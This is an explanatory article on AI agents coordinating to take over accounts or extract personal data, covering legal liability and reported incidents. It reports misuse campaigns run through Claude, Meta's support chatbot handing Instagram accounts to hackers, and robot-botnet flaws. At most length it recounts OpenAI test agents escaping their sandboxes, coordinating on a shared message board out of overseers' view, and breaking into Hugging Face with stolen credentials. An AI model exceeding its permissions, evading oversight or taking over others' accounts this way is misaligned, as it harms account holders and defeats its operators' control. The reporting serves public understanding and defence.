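# Robots and AI agents that coordinate to take over accounts or extract personal data: liability and prevention

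## What does it mean for robots or AI agents to collude against account holders?

AI agents collude when two or more of them cooperate to serve their own goal, or the goal of the person using them, against the interests of outsiders or the people in charge. For online account holders, the usual harms are account takeover and the extraction of personal data. The subject draws on computer security, research into how groups of AI systems behave, and tort and criminal law. Interest in it grew after July 2026, when about 700 agents run by OpenAI used other people's credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

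### Agents, robots and the people behind them

An AI agent, or agent for short, is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or email. Experts have not settled on an exact definition, as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. The paper, for which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers to discuss civil liability, stresses an agent's ability to act. An ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to use as they choose, whereas an agent sends the email or changes the database itself. The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on which tools it has and whose access it holds.

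A robot is a physical machine that senses and acts. Headline writers often also use the word for software agents, which have no body.

The developer is the company that trains a model or builds an agent from it. The operator is the person or company that sets the agent to work and gives it access. One firm can be both. IMDA's group also listed tool suppliers and the platforms on which others build agents as separate categories. Someone whose account the agents enter often has no contract with any of these firms, and a contract generally protects only its parties.

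### Why one stolen token can be enough

A credential is a password, token or key that a service accepts as proof of identity. Account takeover is the use of someone's online account without permission, whether or not the owner is locked out.

The FBI uses the term "account takeover" mainly for fraud in which criminals seize control of bank, payroll and health-related accounts. Between January and late November 2025, it received more than 5,100 reports of such fraud, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per report, according to The Star's *FBI warns of rapidly growing scam targeting everyday accounts* (2025). Losses for the whole year came to $359.7 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Neither total measures what AI agents did. The schemes the FBI described relied on criminals who posed as bank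 employees or built fake bank websites.

A token can be as valuable as a password. After a user logs in, an identity service issues a token, a small piece of data that the user's browser or app shows to other services. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guide from the US standards body NIST, explain that this spares the user from logging in again for each service. They describe three types of token. An identity token carries information about who the user is, an access token opens a particular service, and a refresh token gets the user's software a new token when the old one expires.

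Many tokens are bearer tokens, which "any party in possession" can use, according to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens. A thief who has a copy may not have to enter a password or pass the check on the phone, because the owner has already done both. Some services tie a token to one device, which makes a copy alone much less useful.

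The account holder may not notice that someone else is reading her mail, because her password and session still work and she may receive no alert. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that in many real cases the only way to detect the compromise was to monitor account activity and examine the service's logs, and an ordinary account holder sees little of either. In one attack they describe, foreign actors used forged tokens to access senior officials' email and took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

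Stopping the misuse can also take time. Many large systems let each application check a token without contacting a central server, so nobody can cancel every copy at once. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend that access and identity tokens generally last no more than an hour, though refresh tokens may last longer. Their advice is for US federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them, and consumer services may do better or worse.

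Extracting personal data means copying information about identifiable people without their permission. It often follows a takeover, and then it also harms people other than the account's owner, since a mailbox, for example, contains their messages too. Agents can also extract personal data without a takeover by combining details from different sites, such as an address and an employer, to reveal something that no single page did.

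### When is a group of agents colluding?

Identical behaviour is weak evidence that agents are colluding, even when the damage is just as bad. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that decisions can match because of a common cause as well as because of communication. Common causes are widespread among software agents because software is easy to duplicate, and copies of one model will often do much the same thing when given the same task. For example, if ten thousand agents try to enter accounts at one bank on the same night, they could be conspiring, or they could be copies of one script running independently.

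Agents that share information are coordinating, whether or not anyone asked them to, because each can change its behaviour in response to what another has found. Most of this coordination is harmless, as when the scheduling agents in an office compare calendars. But the same channel could carry a stranger's password, and an investigator would have to know what the agents shared to tell whether the coordination was harmless.

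The clearest case of collusion is when agents divide up work towards a goal that outsiders would reject. One agent gathers names, another works out which accounts belong to them, and others copy the messages. Each job might look like routine office work, so a reviewer who checked the agents one at a time could approve them all and miss what the group was doing.

Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three ways a group of agents can go wrong. They distinguish the three by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how closely the agents' goals agree.

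Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Conflict arises between agents whose goals only partly agree. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. The definition covers wars and lawsuits, as well as everyday cases such as an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

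Collusion is successful but unwanted cooperation, such as when agents pool stolen credentials to read a stranger's mail. Two family assistants that lock each other out by repeatedly changing a shared password have miscoordinated rather than colluded.

In economics and law, collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Lawyers call it explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that these tests apply neatly to AI agents, because it is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program and because agents can influence one another in ways that hardly resemble a conversation. They also drop the usual assumption that colluders are rivals who have agreed to stop competing. In their view, agents with the same goal can collude if people do not want them to cooperate in that way, and they call such agents "jointly misaligned".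 Under the narrower definition, a group of copies working for one company would hardly count as colluding, because they have nothing to compete over.

The wider definition leaves a gap because "unwanted" has to mean unwanted by someone, and a thief wants his own agents to cooperate. For account holders, the sensible test is whether the cooperation harms outsiders, defies the people in charge of the agents, or both.

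### Four cases

Who planned the harm, and whose agents carried it out, matters a great deal for both blame and prevention. Four cases cover most of the possibilities:

1. A person directs many agents to do harm. A fraudster gives 500 agents a list of stolen bank credentials and tells them to find the accounts with the most money. The agents split the list and report back to him.
2. An outsider hijacks agents or robots that belong to others. A criminal takes control of several thousand home-cleaning robots and uses their cameras to record the people who own them. The manufacturer and the owners wanted nothing from the robots except clean floors.
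3. One company's agents coordinate in a harmful way that nobody asked for. A firm tells a group of agents to fill in missing phone numbers in its customer database. One of them comes across a password to another company's records and shares it, and the group copies out thousands of entries.
4. Agents of different companies interact and the harm comes from the combination. A customer's shopping assistant gives a retailer's agent her date of birth, and a delivery firm's agent supplies her address and phone number. The retailer's agent merges the details and passes on a profile that neither she nor the delivery firm agreed to share.

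*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses a similar scheme from criminology, taken from Hayward and Maas, that divides crimes into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The fraudster with 500 agents commits a crime with AI. Case 2 is both a crime against AI and a crime with AI, because the hijacker attacks an AI system and then uses it. Case 3 is closest to a crime by AI. Case 4 fits least well, because the scheme sorts crimes by an AI system's role, while the harm in case 4 comes from several systems together. Campedelli argues that criminologists need to study interactions between machines in their own right.

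He also warns against calling every bad outcome a crime. Deviant behaviour departs from what people expect of a system. Unlawful behaviour breaks a rule, such as a privacy regulation. Criminal behaviour breaks the criminal law, and one of his examples is unauthorised intrusion into a computer system. The agents in case 4 might only be deviant, but their victim could be just as exposed.

Case 4 has at least one real precedent, though it concerned petrol. From 2017 many German filling stations adopted software that sets prices partly by monitoring competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and others which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude. It supports the general point that systems with different owners can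 jointly cause harm, but the harm was to motorists, through petrol prices, so it is weak evidence of how often agents will jointly harm account holders. The opportunities should grow, since IMDA's group expects agents to deal increasingly with other organisations' agents.

### Who answers for an agent in law

A victim cannot sue an AI agent in Singapore, England, the European Union or the United States. In most jurisdictions, according to an overview in the Solicitors Journal, only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties or pay damages, and AI agents are not legal persons. IMDA's group started from the same position. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), so did the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that published its legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. A court must therefore connect the agent's actions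 to a person or company, which is called legal attribution.

Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer often has to pay for the wrongs of an employee. Nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person. However, an employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses one, the Taskforce's lawyers conclude, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. An AI agent is also not an agent in the traditional legal sense, which is a person who has authority to act for someone else.

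To succeed in a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. IMDA's group considered a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. On one view, this loss is foreseeable even if the company that deployed the agent never imagined theft, because it could have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial losses. The law does not usually require the exact manner of the harm to be foreseeable. Some members went further and argued that agents are now so well known for unexpected behaviour that such behaviour is itself foreseeable.

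That argument is more convincing for stolen money than for stolen messages. A company that deploys a trading agent expects some risk of financial loss, while a leak of private correspondence may count as a different type of harm. If nobody could have foreseen that type of harm, the victim may have to bear the loss. But if several companies were at fault, joint and several liability may allow her to collect the whole sum from any one of them.

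English lawyers are fairly confident that the law of negligence can deal with harm caused by AI. According to Burges Salmon, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's lawyers think that a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly not be liable for uses it could not foresee. But the Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers only unintended harm and leaves out data protection law, so it is more useful for cases 3 and 4 than for the fraudster or the hijacker.

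Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took care, but the victim must still prove certain facts, such as that a product was defective and that the defect caused her loss. The classic English example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of IMDA's lawyers thought an agent that behaves unexpectedly was somewhat like the escaping water, but others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things.

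England's strict product liability law covers AI inside a physical machine but probably does not cover software alone, so victims of a faulty cleaning robot could have quite different rights from victims of a faulty email assistant. A European Union directive removes much of that difference by treating software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

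Many crimes, and some civil claims, also require a particular state of mind (mens rea in criminal law). Depending on the law, this may be intent, knowledge or recklessness (roughly, knowingly taking a serious risk). When an agent follows its instructions, a court can look to the state of mind of the person who gave them, so using agents doesn't protect the fraudster in case 1. In case 3 the agents did something the company didn't want, and there may be no person who intended the break-in or knew about it.

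The nearest court decision is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure, and one side wanted the trades cancelled, arguing that the other knew of the mistake. A majority of the judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had known of no mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw those prices could have thought them genuine. The programs followed fixed rules, so their programmer could work out in advance what they would do. Developers often can't predict what an AI agent will do, and IMDA's group left open whether the majority's test would apply to such an agent.

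## How do people already use groups of agents and hijacked machines to reach accounts and data?

Criminals directed large groups of machines long before AI agents existed. A botnet is a group of computers or other connected devices that someone has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Its controller can make thousands of machines try stolen passwords on one website at the same time. This is an older form of case 2, in which an outsider hijacks other people's machines.

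The machines in a traditional botnet follow fixed instructions. If a login page changes, a person has to rewrite the program, and if the program copies a million emails, a person has to find the ones worth money. An agent can do much of this itself, because it can try something else after a failure and read what it has stolen. Several agents can also take different parts of one job, whereas the machines in a botnet mostly do the same thing.

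Since August 2025, AI companies and security firms have described a series of campaigns in which criminals or spies used agents to reach accounts and data. Most of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from those companies, and each saw only part of what happened.

### One criminal with one coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal obtained thousands of people's records, which contained social security numbers, bank account details and medical information.

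The agent was especially useful after the theft. It sorted the stolen files, used each victim's finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. It also drafted other plans for making money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals whose details were in it. Those people were exposed because an organisation held their records, so stronger passwords on their own accounts would not have helped them.

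Anthropic gave no percentage for the AI's share of the work, and its descriptions differ in emphasis. OODA Loop reported that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in this operation. Both statements can be true if a person gave the orders and Claude carried them out, but the first suggests much more independence. Anthropic also did not report whether any victims paid.

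The case involved one person and one tool, so it is evidence of how much a single criminal can now do, but provides little evidence about coordination between agents.

SecuriTricks' *Vibe Hacking* (2026), a summary of research by the security company Trend Micro, describes a campaign that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between December 2025 and January 2026. Trend Micro found that the attacker's software passed prompts to Claude and ran commands based on the answers. A second campaign targeted Brazilian financial institutions from April 2026. Trend Micro tracks the two separately because the overlap between them may be a coincidence. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also describes two clusters of AI-assisted attacks in Latin America and found that they used some of the same relay infrastructure. The same people might be behind both clusters, or two groups might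 have used the same supplier.

### Spies who divided the work among agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a clearer example of agents working together. Anthropic detected the operation that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions, so most of the targets may have kept the spies out.

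A person began each attack by choosing a target. A coordinating program then split the job into small tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. One agent might check whether a credential worked while another copied data. The program used the results to set the next tasks. The spies had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing, and each task looked harmless on its own.

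The agents therefore did not need to know about one another or the crime to work as a group. An investigator might find no messages in which they agreed on a plan, because the plan was in the program that gave them their tasks. This matters for how collusion is defined.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting account details from a database and sorting them, while a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Across the campaign, the agents collected user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data.

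The 80 to 90% figure covers only tactical work. People chose the victims and set the campaign's aims. They also approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final selection of data. Those decisions took little time, but they matter most for blame. A court that knew who made them could easily identify a person who intended the intrusion.

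The estimate may also be imprecise. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but published no calculation, and it could see only what the spies did with Claude. The company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could use to check its account, so outsiders have to take the number largely on trust. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its report urges security teams to adopt AI for defence, though this doesn't show that it exaggerated.

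Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The spies had to check its results, which reduced the advantage of using agents.

### More than 400 banks targeted, an unknown number breached

The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that a criminal group called CyberCartel used agents to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. This is the largest claim about agents and bank accounts, and it comes from Straiker, a startup that sells security products for AI agents. Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, published in October 2026, is named after an attack system that the startup attributes to the group.

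The figure of 400 refers to targets, and Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* warns readers not to take it as the number of successful break-ins. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* treats it that way in its headline, with the words "stolen from over 400 institutions". DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* points out that Straiker gave no total for the institutions breached or the money taken.

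Straiker counted 4,493 records in a database from the group's systems, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). Spread evenly across 400 institutions, that would be about 11 records each, far fewer than a bank has customers. The group may have kept other data elsewhere, but this database is poor evidence of mass theft from 400 banks. It could still be very damaging to the people in it, since some records contained passwords and access keys.

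The division of labour is the more novel part of the claim. According to SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, a South Korean report on the findings, CyberCartel used agents based on xAI's Grok to gather information about the targets. Four agents based on Claude looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model acted as commander. The group also used Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If this is right, each AI company could see only the part of the operation that ran on its own model, so none could easily have recognised the whole.

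Straiker's findings suggest that the agents stole passwords and customer data and entered some bank accounts with little human help. But there is no estimate of the AI's share of the work comparable to Anthropic's. When the models refused a request, the attackers used code they had written in advance, so part of the operation was ordinary automation.

Some outside evidence supports the account. DonanımHaber reports that journalists at The Information saw records of sensitive data stolen from one financial institution. Ken Huang, an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco who reviewed the research, thought it showed how criminals were automating attacks that AI companies had until then warned about only in general terms. Anthropic investigated and revoked a credential that the group had used to reach Claude, while xAI was still examining the activity. This evidence makes it likely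 that criminals used these models against banks, but it doesn't establish the scale. Straiker has not named the institutions, so customers cannot find out whether theirs is among them, and Infobae notes that the damage and each suspect's responsibility still need independent corroboration.

A smaller campaign in November 2026 has better evidence of loss. The security company SOCRadar found a server that a criminal had left open on the internet, containing logs from AI agents and the stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the criminal targeted 26 payment and affiliate providers in nine days and took 737,793 different card numbers from three of them. About 400,000 of the cards had not expired, and about 185,000 came with their security codes. At around $3 a target, the attempts on all 26 would have cost about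 $80.

SOCRadar was less sure who or what took the card numbers, but judged with medium confidence that agents had extracted them. It had not seen the cards on sale and did not name the companies. Cardholders would have had no reason to suspect anything, since they may never have heard of the firm that processed their payments.

Other warnings are too vague to count as evidence of coordinated agents. In November 2026, CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The term "AI-assisted" could cover an attack by many agents or by one person who used a chatbot to improve an email.

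### How common are such campaigns?

Published cases are a poor guide to how often criminals use groups of agents, because companies choose the most striking ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include an espionage campaign by a Russian-aligned group against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic cautioned that the cases "aren't typical misuse", as WDBO reported, and called them the most notable and novel it had found.

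Anthropic also studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk users in orchestration, meaning how well they organised the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. That fits the espionage case, in which the spies relied mostly on standard security tools and put their own effort into connecting them to Claude. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and criminals who escaped notice, or who ran a model on their own computers, could behave differently.

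### Meta's support chatbot and the Instagram takeovers

Criminals can use a company's own AI agent to take over accounts. In the spring of 2026, hackers asked an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's parent company, to link victims' Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. They then reset the passwords and took over the accounts. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) discusses a video of one such takeover.

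Meta told the US state of Maine that hackers had likely taken over 20,225 accounts in this way, the journalist Emma Roth reported. The takeovers ran from 17 April to 31 May, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*. That is about 450 accounts a day. The hackers' claims coincided with the hijacking of several prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora, according to a 404 Media report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In March, Meta had advertised the same assistant as a way to prevent account takeovers.

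Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, protected people. Roth reports that the victims' accounts did not have it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that hackers could request a password reset even for accounts that did. Both can be true, because requesting a reset does not necessarily get a hacker into the account. But according to CPO Magazine, some victims claimed that the chatbot had bypassed the second check altogether.

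Some owners struggled to recover their accounts. CPO Magazine quotes a user who spent six hours trying to reach a human and complained that "one AI stole it and another can't fix it". Hackers reportedly kept hijacking accounts for a day after Meta declared the problem solved, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta says the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code that failed to check the email address properly. If so, this was partly an ordinary software failure, and a human support worker using the same system might have made the same mistake. But a human could not have repeated it 20,000 times in six weeks. Meta had also chosen to let the assistant start a process that could give a stranger control of an account.

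The hackers coordinated by sharing screenshots and instructions on Telegram, and each then used the same assistant to reach the accounts. As far as the evidence shows, no agents colluded. The incident also fits case 2 only loosely, because the hackers did not have to seize control of Meta's system, which carried out their requests.

### What Moltbook exposed

An outsider could also try to take over a group of agents that other people have already set up. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages, briefly made that possible early in 2026. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a database that anyone on the internet could read and change. It contained 1.5 million agent tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

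An outsider could use one of these tokens to impersonate the agent it belonged to, according to Neowin. *Agents run amok*, from the identity software company Okta, gives the example of a popular agent that suddenly promotes a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme. Okta adds that the database linked agents to their owners' names and Twitter handles. An outsider could therefore also have identified an agent's owner.

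The leaked private messages also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk. Neowin counts 4,060 private conversations in the database, some of which contained readable OpenAI keys that agents had shared. An OpenAI key could let a stranger use someone's OpenAI account, whereas a Moltbook token gives control of an agent's identity on Moltbook.

Moltbook was also less autonomous than it seemed. Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, about 88 agents per person. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Conversations on Moltbook are therefore weak evidence of what agents do without direction.

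Wiz told Moltbook about the flaw immediately, and Moltbook fixed it. The researchers showed that a criminal could have taken over the agents and read the messages, but not that one had. The owners' data was at risk because one company had stored all of it in one badly protected place, and the agents did not coordinate to expose anyone.

### Could someone hijack a group of robots?

The best evidence on physical robots comes from tests by security researchers. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid models made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an attacker could use a wireless connection to take complete control of a robot. The researchers warned that an infected robot could then find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them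 automatically, creating a "robot botnet".

How far an infection would spread in practice is uncertain. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that this would depend on how owners had set up their robots and whether they had installed updates. Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to Inside Telecom.

In August 2026 a researcher named Laflamme disclosed further flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid, one of the four earlier models. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that he tested whether an attack could pass from one robot to another, using only two robots in the same room. A warehouse with dozens of robots might be more vulnerable, though nobody has shown this. Unitree had already closed a route through its cloud service that let the owner of one G1 reach other people's robots. As of 27 August, it had not confirmed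 which software version would fix the remaining flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*.

Robots that spread an infection to one another would be coordinating only if the attacker gave them something to do together, such as following a person from room to room with their cameras. The Unitree research shows how an attacker might assemble a group of robots, but it doesn't show that robots have worked together against anyone.

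A story about robot vacuum cleaners comes closer to the hypothetical in case 2, but the sourcing is weaker. Glitchwire's *DJI's Romo P Robot Vacuum Is Drone Tech for Your Floors* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, the owner of a vacuum made by the Chinese company DJI, accidentally gained control of about 7,000 others while trying to steer his own with a game controller. The number needs confirmation from a better source. A flaw in the DJI system that relayed the vacuums' messages had exposed them all together, without any coordination between them, and the other owners had to rely on Azdoufal not to misuse his access.

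## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, which makes this the clearest example so far of case 3, harmful coordination among one company's agents. Willison (2026) called it an "accidental cyberattack". OpenAI didn't intend it, but the agents picked their target and worked on it for days.

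OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, an outside team published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which studied what the agents did and why. Two of the team work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test

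OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a target program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could see the models' full abilities.

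The agents were supposed to work alone. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and got any extra software from an internal store. But the sandboxes shared that store, so one agent could leave something there for another to find.

Many of the tasks were also impossible, because no attack on the given flaw could retrieve the flag. The test's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so the agents that sought help were mostly working on tasks they could not solve honestly.

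About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards than the one used in the test.

### Notes in May and an alert in June

Agents had begun leaving one another messages two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the software store asking others to "upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential for the store, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

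By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project found six Hugging Face users' exposed tokens and used them to create a repository, an online folder for code or data. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, though it means its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts six weeks earlier.

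OpenAI had a better chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the store unavailable. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy, which also erased the message board. It let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

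OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. But its responders had identified a message board on 27 June, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Those signals may matter for negligence, because a company that has had a warning will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

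### From a new message board to the break-in

The agents had a new message board by 8 July. The agent that started the main one had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that others were using the same store and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

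OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. That number is OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials, and neither source explains the difference. Agents spent much of the day asking for access to private datasets, and a few succeeded. At some point during the incident, one agent chose a particular stolen token because the owner's account looked well established, which made approval more likely.

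Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials extracted internal information from a Hugging Face server, including credentials for the company's own systems. Hundreds of agents then stopped other work to join in. By late afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

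Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The total includes the agents' preparations before they got into Hugging Face. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about 44% of the total, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

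About 700 agents took part in the attack. This figure is less certain than the count of 1,200 agents on the message board, which matches a simple text search of the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues got the 700 by having an AI model classify the records, and the model also counted agents that had only helped, for example by searching for exposed credentials. Some agents may have taken part only briefly. Still, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

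The attack weakened considerably before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 of the main coordinators identified in the analysis. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

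Hugging Face blamed an "autonomous AI agent system" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents and was still running ExploitGym.

On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. After contacting Hugging Face, it realised that both companies were probably investigating the same event, and it blocked the test completely. Its staff also disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

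OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July.

The alert that led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face came six days after the attack ended, and it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible.

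### Whose accounts and data did the agents reach?

The agents used accounts and systems that belonged to several outsiders:

- **Hugging Face users.** The agents used credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They also downloaded a large private file of cybersecurity test material from a user's account.
- **A user of an unnamed online service.** The agents found this person's or company's leaked credentials and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store files, including other credentials.
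- **A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.** The agents took over an environment that the customer had left open without a login, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised.

Using the exposed credentials was account takeover, even if every owner could still log in. The owners would have had little reason to suspect an OpenAI test. Anyone else could also have found the credentials, so part of the weakness lay outside OpenAI.

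It is less clear whether the agents extracted personal data. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

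Most of what OpenAI describes is test material, source code and credentials. But agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, and some retrieved private database records and shared them on the message board. OpenAI says agents also accessed Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Databases and staff messages often contain personal information, but OpenAI does not say what was in the records or whether the agents read any messages.

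The agents also risked exposing private data to other people. They encrypted some of the material they copied, but in one case an agent put rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### How the group organised itself

OpenAI's agents divided up the work themselves, whereas in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a program built by the spies gave each agent its tasks.

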